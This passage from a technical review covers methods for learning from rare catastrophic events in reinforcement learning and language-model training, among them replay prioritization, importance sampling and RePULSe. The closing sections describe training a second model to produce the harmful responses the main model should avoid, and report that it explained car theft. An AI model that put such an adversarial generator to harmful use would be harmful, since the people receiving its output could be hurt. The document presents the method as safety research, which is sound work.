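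Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on how much return this caution can sacrifice when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the best policy without the penalty visits danger states. The penalty lowers that policy's average return by at most λε per step. The policy that is best under the penalty must score at least as high with the penalty applied, and removing the penalty can only raise its score. So its true average return is at most λε below the best possible.

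With λ = 40, the value for Adventure Seeker, and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 per step. If the best policy is in danger more than one step in 40, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. This may happen in a job like driving an ambulance, which can't be done well without entering risky traffic. The bound covers only lost reward, so it doesn't limit how many catastrophes remain. It also assumes that training finds the best policy.

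A second theorem covers the fear model's errors, which shrink as the number of examples N grows. The proof bounds the error by 3,200(V + log 1/δ)/N, where V (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the model is and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Even with V = 100, N has to pass 320,000 before the bound drops below 1. Few problems with rare catastrophes will have that many labelled states.

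The experiments went better than the theory requires. On Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, the radius mattered a great deal. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model's warning came exactly five moves before the failure, too late to recover, so Lipton and colleagues increased the radius to 20.

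Lipton and colleagues tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, and the results varied. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often than DQN. In Freeway, it learned quickly, while DQN never scored within the time limit. In Seaquest, it scored higher but died about as often as DQN. The researchers suggest that the agent may have been trading lives for points.

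They also tried a simpler method, replaying catastrophic states more often, but it did not improve on DQN. They report this in one sentence, without figures, so the evidence is weak, but it is the most direct test here of whether replaying disasters is enough. It likely failed because the stored crash corrects the estimate for the last step, when it may be too late to brake, whereas the fear penalty reaches back 5 or 20 steps.

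### Replaying surprising transitions more often

*Prioritized experience replay* needs no list of catastrophes. The measure that Schaul and colleagues use is the *TD error* (temporal-difference error), the gap between the estimate for an action and the estimate suggested by the next observed step:

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Each transition gets a priority $p_i=|\delta_i|$ plus a small constant, and the algorithm draws it with probability

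$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

Sampling is uniform when α = 0 and proportional to the error when α = 1. New transitions enter at the highest priority so that each is replayed soon.

Since this changes the sampling distribution, Schaul and colleagues multiply each update by an importance weight, $w_i=(1/(N\,P(i)))^{\beta}$, where N is the number of stored transitions and β = 1 gives the full correction. For the version above, they set α = 0.6 and raised β from 0.4 to 1 over training, because they reasoned that bias matters most near the end.

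Suppose a buffer holds 9,999 routine transitions with a TD error of 1 and one emergency with a TD error of 10,000. The last column shows the emergency's number of draws times its weight, compared with the same product for one routine transition.

| Setting | Emergency's share of draws | Weight relative to routine | Draws × weight relative to routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (α = 0) | 0.01% | 1 | 1 |
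| α = 0.6, β = 0 | 2.45% | 1 | 251 |
| α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 2.45% | 0.11 | 28 |
| α = 0.6, β = 1 | 2.45% | 0.004 | 1 |

Full correction restores exactly the objective of uniform replay, but it still reduces the noise that comes from rare events. With batches of 32, about 55% now contain the emergency, compared with 0.3% under uniform draws, so the network takes many small steps where it would otherwise take a rare large one. Partial correction reduces this noise too, but it also changes the objective.

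On 49 Atari games, the standard benchmark at the time, prioritized replay raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106% of the gap between random and human play, with gains on 41 games. Schaul and colleagues also ran a small test on handwritten digits, after removing 99% of the training examples of 0 to 4. With α = 1 and no correction, prioritized sampling performed nearly as well as a network trained with the scarce digits weighted 100 times as heavily, even though the algorithm had no information about which digits were scarce.

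However, DQN clips rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1, so a loss of 10,000 and a loss of 1 could get the same priority. The Atari results are therefore weak evidence of whether the method finds the states with the largest losses.

### Any change in sampling amounts to a change in the loss

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, worked out which goal partial correction pursues. Take a loss of $|\delta|^{\tau}/\tau$, so that τ = 2 is squared error. Its gradient has size $|\delta|^{\tau-1}$. Prioritized sampling multiplies that by $|\delta|^{\alpha}$, and the correcting weight multiplies it by $|\delta|^{-\alpha\beta}$. On average, then, training follows the same direction as uniform sampling with a loss of exponent

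$$\tau+\alpha-\alpha\beta$$

With β = 1, squared error keeps its exponent of 2, so the estimate converges to the mean. An exponent of 1 would give the median, and an exponent above 2 gives outliers extra influence.

Suppose an action costs 10,000 once in 10,000 times and 1 otherwise, so that its mean cost is 2. If all priorities are up to date, the theorem implies these estimates:

| Loss and sampling | Estimated cost |
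|---|---|
| Squared error, uniform or fully corrected | 2 |
| Squared error, α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 12 |
| Squared error, α = 1, β = 0 | 100 |
| Huber loss, uniform or fully corrected | 1.0001 |
| Huber loss, α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 1.01 |

With squared error, partial correction makes the agent more cautious only because the rare event happens to be a disaster. It would inflate a rare jackpot just as much. DQN commonly uses the *Huber loss*, which is squared for errors below 1 and grows linearly above that. This loss gives the emergency almost no weight, and full correction restores that objective.

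Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether a different loss could replace prioritized sampling. They designed two matched methods, LAP, which prioritizes, and PAL, which samples uniformly with the equivalent loss. On Humanoid, the hardest of five simulated robot tasks, the base algorithm scored about 6,400. Standard prioritized replay lowered that to 5,600, while LAP reached 7,900 and PAL 8,300. LAP and PAL did not differ meaningfully on any of the five tasks, so the gain came from the loss. On Atari, the sampling itself mattered. LAP beat standard prioritized replay on 9 of 10 games, but PAL did worse than standard prioritized replay on 6. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that the games' sparse rewards and long horizons explain this. Those sparse rewards make the games a closer match to rare emergencies than the robot tasks are.

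### Old priorities and missing states

The equivalence holds only if every priority reflects the current network. In practice, the algorithm updates a transition's priority only when it draws that transition. With a million stored transitions and batches of 32, it takes 31,250 training steps to make a million draws.

Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, proved that training on squared error with full prioritization is equivalent to training on a cubic loss, which can reduce large errors faster early in training. They then tested whether it helps to refresh every priority after each update, instead of only those of the drawn samples. Refreshing every priority gave clearly better results when they trained a small network to fit a curve that oscillates rapidly on one half and slowly on the other. It also did better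 on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill.

The second limit is coverage, since the algorithm can only rank experiences already in the buffer. When Pan and colleagues cut the curve-fitting data to 400 examples, most of the advantage of prioritizing disappeared, even when the priorities were up to date.

Panahi and colleagues ran the most careful comparison. They used a chain of 50 states in which the agent starts at the left end, moves left or right, and gets a reward of 1 only on reaching the right end. Prioritized replay should do especially well here, because information about the reward has to propagate back through 49 states. They compared uniform replay with the full method of Schaul and colleagues, a simpler version that samples in proportion to the TD error, and a version that uses a learned estimate of the *expected* TD error to average out noise.

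The first task was to predict the returns of a policy that moves at random. Panahi and colleagues tried over 50 combinations of settings, with 30 runs each. When each state had its own table entry, all three prioritized versions learned faster than uniform replay. With a neural network, the advantage shrank, and the stripped-down version's predictions got worse before they improved. The researchers think this version replayed the final, rewarded step so often that the network began to overrate the neighbouring states as well.

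When the agent also had to choose its actions, prioritized replay no longer had an advantage. Over 50 runs per method, uniform replay did at least as well as every prioritized version with tables, and the results with networks overlapped too much to rank the methods. On Mountain Car, Acrobot, Cart-Pole and Cliffworld, with 100 runs each, no prioritized version learned faster than uniform replay. Refreshing all priorities every ten steps didn't change that. This seems to conflict with the results of Pan and colleagues, but they used a much smaller network on Mountain Car. Each update to a small network may disturb more of its other estimates, which would make old priorities more misleading.

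Cliffworld, which has a rare and large penalty, is the exception. Agents that prioritized by expected error learned no faster there than the others, but they collapsed less often. When disasters are rare, avoiding collapse may matter more than learning faster.

### Replay for language models

Language-model training makes little use of these methods. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the field as almost entirely on-policy and its replay methods as reliant on task-specific rules of thumb. GRPO and similar algorithms use each response for one update and then discard it.

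One reason is that stored responses lose value quickly. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that n old responses are worth at most $n\,e^{-D}$ fresh ones, where D (the KL divergence) measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that generated them. At D = 3, they have lost at least 95% of their value. Standard prioritized replay kept reusing old responses with high priority, and its best score was below that of on-policy training on all seven main tasks.

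Ma and colleagues fix this by lowering the priority of each stored experience as it ages. The base priority is the size of the reward, so a large penalty counts as much as an equally large reward. After Δ training steps, they multiply this priority by $e^{-\Delta/500}$. On a question-answering task with a search engine, the best success rate was 51% with on-policy training, 34% with standard prioritized replay and 74% with the ageing version. On the easier version of a box-pushing puzzle, the scores were 0.49, −0.91 and 2.30, in the same order. Ageing ten times more slowly wouldn't be a safe default, because raising the constant from 500 to 1,500 already made training fail on that puzzle.

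Reward size comes closest to measuring stakes of all the priorities in use, but lowering priority with age undoes part of the benefit. An emergency with a reward of −10,000 starts with 10,000 times the priority of a routine loss of 1. After about 4,600 steps without another emergency, a new routine loss has higher priority. By then, a model that has learned to avoid the emergency may need to train on it again. Lipton and colleagues could keep their danger buffer forever because it stores only which states came before a catastrophe. Those records go out of date more slowly than stored responses, which are outdated once the current model would no longer write them.

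In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) are stricter still and drop every response after ten training steps. They replay responses with large advantages more often, alongside a full batch of new ones. They leave out the weights that would correct for this uneven sampling, because full correction is meant to produce the same average update as uniform replay. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points across three model sizes. Simple replay gave no consistent gain and hurt the largest of the three models. A single run with a still larger model showed no improvement.

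In the previous section's group of eight responses with one failure, the failure's advantage is seven times as large as each of the others'. With the exponent of 0.5 that Yoo and colleagues use, their method would replay the failure √7 ≈ 2.6 times as often as each of the others, again regardless of the size of the penalty.

Storing prompts avoids the problem of old responses, since the model can answer the prompts again. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) ranks mathematics problems by p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate, so problems the model solves half the time come first. In a small trial with 1,000 problems and 250 training steps, this ranking almost always beat random selection.

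The ranking is close to the reverse of what one would want for rare failures. A prompt that the model fails once in 10,000 attempts has a priority of 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for one it fails half the time. In practice, all eight attempts would succeed and the prompt would move to a pool of solved problems. Fatemi retests one problem from that pool every ten steps to guard against forgetting, but eight new attempts would hardly ever reveal such a rare failure.

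Other methods store no failures. *RLEP* (2025), for example, replays trajectories from an already trained model, and Ma and colleagues describe those trajectories as correct. The trials by Ma, Yoo and Fatemi measured average success, not rare, high-stakes failures.

### Surprise, noise and emergencies that never happened

Another weakness of TD error in the emergency example is that it falls to almost zero once the network predicts the crash correctly, however terrible the crash. The priority falls with it, so the algorithm rarely replays the crash. If updates for routine driving later distort the estimate, the stored priority stays low until the algorithm happens to replay the crash again. Prioritized replay therefore offers little protection against the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues describe.

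Transitions with random rewards, by contrast, keep a high TD error even after the agent has nothing left to learn from them. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 stored transitions end in a coin flip between rewards of +1,000 and −1,000. With α = 0.6, they make up 38% of the draws, while the emergency makes up 1.5% even before the network has learned from it. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They tried ranking transitions by how much the error had changed since the last replay, but this worked no better in their nearly deterministic games.

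Expected TD error filters out the coin flips, but it can also filter out an emergency that nothing in the state predicts. A loss of 10,000 that occurs at random once in 10,000 times adds only 1 to the expected error.

Replaying a crash also can't teach the agent what it should have done. The record contains only the action the car took, such as holding speed. Training on it lowers the estimated value of holding speed, but the agent needs other experience to learn whether braking or swerving would have worked.

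An agent can store and replay an emergency only after it has experienced one. If one episode in 10,000 contains an emergency, the agent needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of encountering one. Schaul and colleagues tested replay on a chain of n states, where a random sequence of actions reaches the reward with probability $2^{-n}$. When the buffer held a single success, prioritized replay learned from it with far fewer updates than uniform replay, but it did not make that first success more likely.

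Pan and colleagues proposed learning a model of the environment and searching it for states with large TD errors, including states missing from the buffer because the agent had never visited them. This consistently beat prioritized replay on four small control tasks, but most of those tests used the true environment as the model. A model learned only from uneventful drives would have no data on what happens when the lane is blocked.

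## What is gained by making rare events more frequent in training?

Replay can only repeat emergencies the agent has already experienced, but a simulator can produce them whenever engineers want. This removes the wait for the first emergency and most of the noise in estimating how much harm emergencies do. The gain can be very large, but it depends on knowing how often emergencies really occur and having a way to trigger them. Researchers can't directly trigger a language model's rare outputs, so they have to train a second model to produce them.

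### From a million episodes to a hundred

In the emergency example, emergencies add 1 to the average loss per episode. Suppose engineers want to estimate that contribution to within 10%, meaning a standard error of 0.1. Under ordinary sampling, an episode contributes 10,000 with probability 0.0001 and otherwise nothing. The standard deviation of this contribution is about 10,000 × √0.0001 = 100, and averaging n episodes divides it by √n. Setting 100/√n equal to 0.1 gives n = 1,000,000. (The figure of 250,000 episodes in an earlier section was for the whole average loss of 2, where 10% allows twice the error.)

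Owen (2018) shows in *Monte Carlo* that estimating the probability ε of a rare event generally takes about 100/ε samples. An event that happens once in a billion times would take 100 billion samples.

Now suppose the simulator stages an emergency in half of the episodes. As before, each emergency gets an importance weight of 0.0002, so it contributes 0.0002 × 10,000 = 2, and each routine episode contributes 0. The average is still 1, but the standard deviation drops from 100 to 1. The standard error is therefore 1/√n, which reaches 0.1 after n = 100 episodes.

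With ordinary sampling, the engineers have to estimate both how often emergencies occur and how much each one costs. The weight of 0.0002 already accounts for the frequency, so they need the staged episodes only to estimate the cost. If every emergency cost exactly 10,000, one staged emergency would be enough. The costs of real emergencies vary, so the engineers need more than 100 episodes, though usually far fewer than a million.

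Training benefits in the same way. Under ordinary sampling, the average gradient from emergencies is at most 0.01 times the typical size of a single-episode gradient estimate. When half of the episodes contain emergencies, that limit rises to √0.5, or about 0.71.

The weights leave the objective unchanged, so they don't help when the objective or the network is the problem. The car that can't tell a concrete block from a cardboard box would still learn to brake for neither, but from fewer episodes.

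### How often should emergencies appear?

Owen gives the best proposal distribution for estimating an average. If p(x) is the true probability of a situation x and f(x) is the quantity to average, the ideal is to draw x with probability

$$q^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\,|f(x)|}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,|f(x')|}$$

The best way to estimate the average loss is to sample each kind of episode in proportion to its probability times its loss. This product is 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 for emergencies and 0.9999 × 1 = 0.9999 for routine episodes, so emergencies should make up almost exactly half of the sample. The weighted loss of every episode then equals the true average, 1.9999, so a single episode is enough to find it.

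Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, because it requires knowing every f(x) in advance. In training, f is the gradient, which also changes as the policy learns. Practical methods therefore start from a guess at the distribution and adjust it.

### Turning up the rate of known rare events

An early method of this kind comes from Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. They consider rare events that happen whatever the agent does, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. They split the environment's behaviour into two parts:

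$$p(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\varepsilon)\,f(s'\mid s,a)+\varepsilon\,g(s'\mid s)$$

Here f describes normal operation, g describes what happens in a rare event, and ε is the true probability of a rare event. The simulator lets the engineers replace ε with a higher rate $\hat\varepsilon$, while f and g stay as they are and can remain unknown. A rare transition gets the weight ε/$\hat\varepsilon$, and a normal one gets (1 − ε)/(1 − $\hat\varepsilon$). The algorithm multiplies the target of each value update by this weight:

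$$\delta=w\,[\,r+\gamma \hat v(s')\,]-\hat v(s)$$

It starts with $\hat\varepsilon$ = 1/2 and keeps two running estimates for each state. T is how much rare transitions contribute to the state's value, and U is how much normal transitions contribute. After each step it sets

$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{|T|}{|T|+|U|}$$

and keeps the result away from 0 and 1, so that neither kind of transition disappears from the data. This is the ideal share from above, estimated during training. In the emergency example it would settle at about one half.

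Frank and colleagues first tested their algorithm on small random environments with ten normal states and one rare state, which the environment entered with probability 0.001. They gave ordinary value learning 2,300 transitions for every one that their algorithm received, enough for a 90% chance of including a rare event. Their algorithm still had the lower error, averaged over 70 runs. It also did almost as well as an older algorithm that requires knowing and controlling every transition probability in the environment.

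Frank and colleagues' larger test was a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. A simple fixed policy built the cheapest kind of network, a tree with nine links, where the failure of any link cut off some cities and incurred heavy penalties for undelivered data. Each link failed about once every 1,460 days. They put the daily chance of at least one failure at 0.00896, although nine such links would give about 0.006. Their algorithm raised this chance to 0.155, as if each link failed every 54 days. Its value estimate settled quickly, while the estimate from ordinary sampling fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value. The speed mattered because each simulated episode covered ten years and took a lot of computation.

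Both tests evaluated a fixed policy. They show that a planner could learn sooner how bad a fragile network is, but the algorithm did not design a better network. Frank and colleagues also assumed that the engineers know which events matter, can adjust how often those events occur in training, and know their true rate.

### Learning which conditions matter

Engineers often know which conditions they can vary in a simulator, such as the wind around a helicopter, but not which combinations lead to a crash. Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, call these conditions *environment variables* and learn a proposal distribution over them while the policy trains. After each simulated episode, the algorithm makes two updates:

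1. It updates the policy with an ordinary policy gradient, multiplied by the episode's importance weight so that the gradient still points, on average, toward a higher true return.
2. It updates the proposal to reduce the variance of that gradient estimate.

The second update makes episodes more frequent if their weighted gradients are large. The weights hold the average gradient fixed, so reducing its variance is the same as reducing the average of its squared size:

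$$\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim f_\psi}\!\left[\left(\frac{p(\tau)}{f_\psi(\tau)}\right)^{2}\lVert g(\tau)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here τ is an episode, p is its true probability, $f_\psi$ is its probability under the proposal with adjustable numbers ψ, and g is its gradient.

Ciosek and Whiteson tested this on a version of Mountain Car in which, in one episode in 100, the landscape shifts to the right and all penalties are 1,000 times as large. If episodes are otherwise alike, sampling in proportion to probability times size of contribution means that these rare events should make up about 91% of the sample. OFFER found proposals close to that without advance information that the events existed. It drew them about 80% of the time when the policy had separate features for normal and rare episodes, and about 90% when both kinds shared features.

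The comparison method used the same policy update but drew episodes at their natural rate. With separate features, it learned to handle normal episodes but made almost no progress on the average penalty, which depends mainly on the rare ones. OFFER learned the normal episodes more slowly, but with shared features it soon caught up on those as well, because skills from the rare episodes carried over. In a harder version, the rare event required two triggers, and two other variables made the road slippery or jittery. OFFER made both triggers frequent, while the settings for the other two variables varied from run to run. Each result is an average of 48 runs.

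OFFER adjusts the proposal using episodes it has already drawn, so it still depends on chance for its first rare event. If it begins near the true distribution, that event takes about 100 episodes to appear in Mountain Car and about 10,000 in the emergency example.

### How a poor proposal produces huge weights

Ciosek and Whiteson prove that, under certain conditions, the policy converges to a local optimum whichever proposal the algorithm uses. When those conditions hold, a poor proposal only slows learning. But one condition limits how much the gradient estimates can vary, and a poor proposal can violate it.

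The danger is greatest when the proposal changes every step of an episode, because the weight of the episode is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose that a hazard appears with probability 1% at each of the 100 steps of a drive, and the engineers raise this to 10% in simulation. A step with a hazard gets a weight of 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and a step without one gets 0.99/0.9 = 1.1. A typical simulated drive now has ten hazards and a weight of $0.1^{10}\times1.1^{90}$, or about 0.0000005. A drive with no hazards has a weight of $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. Such drives make up 37% of real drives but only about one in 38,000 simulated ones. Most batches would therefore give almost no gradient, and very occasionally a single drive without hazards would outweigh all the others.

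Owen estimates the chance that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. Ordinary sampling produced 2 such projects in 10,000. To produce more, Owen first made every task four times as long on average, but one of the 10,000 samples then carried 43% of the total weight, and together the samples were only about as informative as five equally weighted ones. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 samples, this method reduced the variance by a factor of about 1,200 and gave a probability of about 3 in 100,000, which means the estimate from ordinary sampling had been about six times too high.

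A simple precaution, which Owen calls a *defensive mixture*, is to draw part of the sample from the true distribution. If a tenth of the drives come from ordinary traffic, no weight can exceed 10, and at least 3.7% of the drives have no hazards. The mixture is somewhat less efficient than the original proposal if that proposal was already very good.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) tests a robot policy that fails in about 3.6 of 10,000 runs, so ordinary sampling takes roughly 2,800 runs to produce one failure. The paper's method concentrates sampling on critical situations but, as a precaution, leaves every scenario some chance of being drawn.

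Mixtures only help with failures that the proposal includes. Owen gives an example in which an adaptive method estimates the chance that the larger of two independent random numbers exceeds a very high threshold. Either number can exceed it, but the method shifted its samples toward only one of them, and its estimate was about half the true value. A proposal that covers one kind of crash can miss another in the same way, and the weights of the sampled crashes may still look normal. Owen's remedy is to add a component for each known way of failing, which came to about 5,000 for an electrical grid.

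### Choosing simulated conditions without weights

Ciosek and Whiteson also worked on ALOQ, a method that avoids importance weights. In *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) object that OFFER's weighted estimates become unstable if the environment variables affect more than the starting state. ALOQ fits a statistical model (a Gaussian process) that predicts the return for any combination of policy and environment setting, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then estimates a policy's average return by averaging the predicted returns over the true probabilities of the settings. The simulator's runs need no weights because they are used only to fit the model.

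In each round, ALOQ picks a promising policy and then the environment setting whose result would most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's average return. It simulates the policy in that setting and updates the model. It then runs a second test on the policy that currently looks best, since it may only have looked good by luck.

On a simulated robot arm, some angles of one joint carried a 5% risk of breaking the joint, which brought a large penalty. ALOQ learned to avoid those angles while still getting close to the target. Two standard policy gradient methods settled on poor policies and did not recover in 10,000 simulator runs, although both solved the task without the risk of breakage.

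Paul and colleagues also tried a version in which the probabilities themselves were unknown. The agent set the torque on each joint, too much torque could break the joint, and the friction was uncertain. They estimated a distribution over the friction from trial runs and compared three policies:

| Policy | Average cost | Episodes with a cost of 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 19.82 | 0.2% |
| Same model, but friction drawn at random | 25.95 | 5.5% |
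| Best policy for the single most likely friction | 28.76 | 4.2% |

ALOQ achieved this with slightly worse ordinary performance. Its cost was below 20 in 61% of episodes, compared with 67% for the policy tuned to the most likely friction.

The method suits policies with few adjustable numbers, such as three joint angles. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of simulator runs, so ten times as many runs take about 1,000 times as long. That makes it a poor fit for neural networks that need millions of episodes.

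### Wrong probabilities and unrealistic emergencies

If the estimate of the true frequency is wrong, the weights will make the training objective wrong too. For example, if engineers believe emergencies happen once in 10,000 episodes but they really happen once in 1,000, the weighted estimate of their contribution to the average loss will converge to 1 when the correct value is 10. Staging more emergencies reduces the variance of this estimate but doesn't correct the error.

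Frank and colleagues suggest that the rate may be known from records, such as the average failure rate of network links, but they expect that learning it from data would often be difficult. By the calculation above, measuring a rate of one in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million real episodes. Records of these episodes only have to show whether an emergency occurred, so they may be much easier to collect than a million training episodes, but a new product won't have them.

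How much the error matters depends on the policy. If the agent can recognise an emergency, and its network can represent the right response in both emergencies and routine states, the best action in each is the same at any positive weight. The frequency matters when the agent has to take the same action in both, as with the block and the box.

Weighting cannot correct for a simulated emergency that unfolds differently from a real one. If every simulated blockage is the same grey block, the car may learn to brake only for grey blocks, and more frequent blockages just give it more practice at that. Paul and colleagues propose treating uncertain features of the simulator as further environment variables, so that the policy trains across many plausible versions of the simulator, but this covers only the differences that someone has thought to include.

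Paul and colleagues also tested ALOQ on a real six-legged robot. In the simulation, each of the four outer legs had a 10% chance of being shortened and a 5% chance of being missing, which gives 81 combinations of intact, shortened and missing legs. ALOQ searched for a walking pattern that would do well on average across these combinations, so that the robot could keep going until it had adapted to the damage. For the real robot, the researchers allowed damage only to the two rear legs to limit the number of trials. The learned pattern worked well, including with a shortened leg. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but it comes from a small set of failures that they listed in advance.

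### Restarting where the agent does badly

Engineers can't make some dangerous states more frequent by adjusting the environment, such as by changing the weather. For example, a racing car may reach a narrow alley only after a long series of good moves. If the simulator can save and restore states, engineers can start episodes in the alley. This also helps when the agent itself avoids a state where it has a lot to learn, a problem that importance sampling over the environment doesn't address.

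Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, propose a method of this kind called RARE. During training, the algorithm saves states that are unfamiliar or whose value estimates don't fit the next observed step. At regular intervals it stops and simulates many episodes from each saved state to measure how well the current policy does there. It then estimates each state's *regret*:

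$$\text{regret}(s)=\text{best possible performance from } s-\text{current performance from } s$$

The best possible performance is unknown, so RARE estimates it from the best result recorded in similar states. If no such result exists, it assumes perfect performance is possible, which sends the agent back to states about which little is known. New episodes start more often in states with high regret. A second version gives higher replay priority to episodes that began in those states.

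Regret differs from plain failure in states where even a perfect driver will often crash because the simulated car sometimes fails to accelerate as intended. Training there for a long time achieves little. Gros and colleagues built a map with such a region and found that a version of the method that didn't use regret spent too many updates on it and ended with a lower chance of reaching the goal.

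On one racetrack map, agents trained with DQN reached the goal with a probability of 0.50. The probability was 0.74 with RARE and 0.65 with Go-Explore, an earlier method that restores states to explore but ignores how well the agent does in them. In a grid world with a door and moving obstacles, DQN never found the goal, and RARE did better than Go-Explore. On the easiest racetrack, RARE did about as well as the other methods. The averages leave out agents that never reached the goal.

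Even at a success rate of 0.74, the car fails in about a quarter of its drives, so these experiments concern hard tasks more than rare disasters. RARE also doesn't reweight episodes to match their natural frequency. It improves performance in saved states but leaves less practice for other states, although it reserves a share of episodes for the normal starting states to prevent forgetting. Its regret estimate can also be wrong. For example, a car heading for a wall too fast to stop may seem able to do better because a slightly slower car in nearly the same place survived.

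### Language models need a second model to find rare outputs

Developers can add rare prompts to the training set, but they can't control rare responses in the same way, because the model produces them. Starting the model partway through a bad response helps only if someone already has the beginning of one.

Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second language model to write the responses that the first should avoid. They call the method RePULSe. For each prompt x, they define a target distribution over responses y,

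$$\sigma(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)}$$

where p is the model in training, r is the score from a reward model, and β sets how strongly the target favours low scores. Suppose that a prompt has a good response with a score of 5 and a bad one with a score of −5, which the model writes once in 10,000 times. With β = 1, the exponential multiplies the bad response's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and its share of the target is 69%.

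Knowing the target doesn't help if the samples never contain the bad response. The second model, q, is the proposal that finds it. It can start as a copy of p, and each training step then goes as follows:

1. The proposal q writes several responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. Each response gets the weight $p\,e^{-\beta r}/q$, and the algorithm rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
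3. An update to q makes the heavily weighted responses more likely, with the aim of covering many kinds of bad response and not just the easiest one to find.
4. The model p writes its own responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm computes the usual policy gradient from them.
5. An update to p combines that gradient with a second term, which lowers the log-probability of q's responses in proportion to their weights. A constant α sets the strength of this term.

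The importance weights here serve a different purpose from those in OFFER. They correct the samples toward σ, the distribution that favours bad responses, rather than toward the model's natural behaviour, so the added term changes the objective. Zhao and colleagues usually found that α between 0.1 and 0.2 worked best, because higher values lowered the average return too much.

### Why the added loss can keep working

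Under ordinary training, each halving of a bad response's probability u takes twice as long as the one before. In the same simple case, with two possible responses and one adjustable number, the added term moves that number by

$$\alpha\,(s-u),\qquad s=\frac{u\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{u\,e^{\beta\Delta}+1-u}$$

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and s is the bad response's share of the target. As long as s stays near 1, the push stays nearly constant, and every halving takes about the same time. The push fades once u falls well below $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, which is one in 22,000 for the numbers above. A larger β moves that point much lower. Zhao and colleagues usually had the best results with β between 5 and 30, depending on the scale of the scores. At such values, the practical limit is whether q can still find the bad response.

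One weakness of the formula is that the added push can't exceed α, because s can't exceed 1. This holds whether the bad response is worse by 10 points or by 10,000, so a disastrous answer to one prompt can get the same extra correction as a merely poor answer to another. The ordinary policy gradient used alongside it does account for the size of the penalty, but only for responses that p generates itself.

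Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on DistilGPT2, a very small language model, which had to continue the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens. Because the continuations were so short, they could calculate the exact probability of an offensive word. Standard training soon stalled, as described earlier, but RePULSe kept reducing this probability much further, with nearly the same average reward. The test shows the mechanism clearly, but the resulting model was hardly useful. By the end it typically wrote phrases such as "member member", because the classifier that supplied the reward gave them high scores and nothing in the objective preserved normal language.

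### Results in two larger settings

The other two experiments used a mixture of harmful and ordinary prompts, 20,000 in all, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of scores | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
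| Score that counts as bad | below −5 | below −7 |
| Test responses per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs averaged | 10 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods by plotting average return against the share of bad responses on new prompts. RePULSe gave a better trade-off in both settings, though in the first its advantage appeared only where bad responses were already rarest. It also beat a version that used p as the proposal, which supports the view that a separate proposal matters. RePULSe models seemed to resist automated attacks somewhat better, but that test used only ten prompts.

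Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the tests can't show what happens to extremely rare failures. A model that fails once in a million responses would most likely produce no failures in 10,000. The tests also relied on the reward model's scores to identify bad responses. On harmless prompts, q mostly learned to write nonsense, because that was the easiest way to get a low score.

RePULSe needs a set of responses from each of two models at every step, which roughly doubles the computing time. For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of responses, so RePULSe made half as many updates to p. It still performed better because the models were close to the point where more training stops helping. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, training took longer to level off, and ordinary methods with twice as many updates did much better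 than RePULSe. The researchers expect RePULSe to outperform them in this setting too, given enough computing time, but they have not shown it.

Several other methods look for rare outputs or conditions, but with different goals. CeSoR uses the cross-entropy method to learn a proposal distribution that helps improve the worst outcomes instead of the average. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses an altered copy of a language model as its proposal, while *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and allocates more of the sampling budget to promising partial responses. Both language-model methods measure how probable a rare response is, but don't train the model to make it less likely.

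A capable proposal model would itself be dangerous. In the experiments, q explained how to steal a car, which p refused to do, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a stronger q could do serious harm if someone stole or released it.

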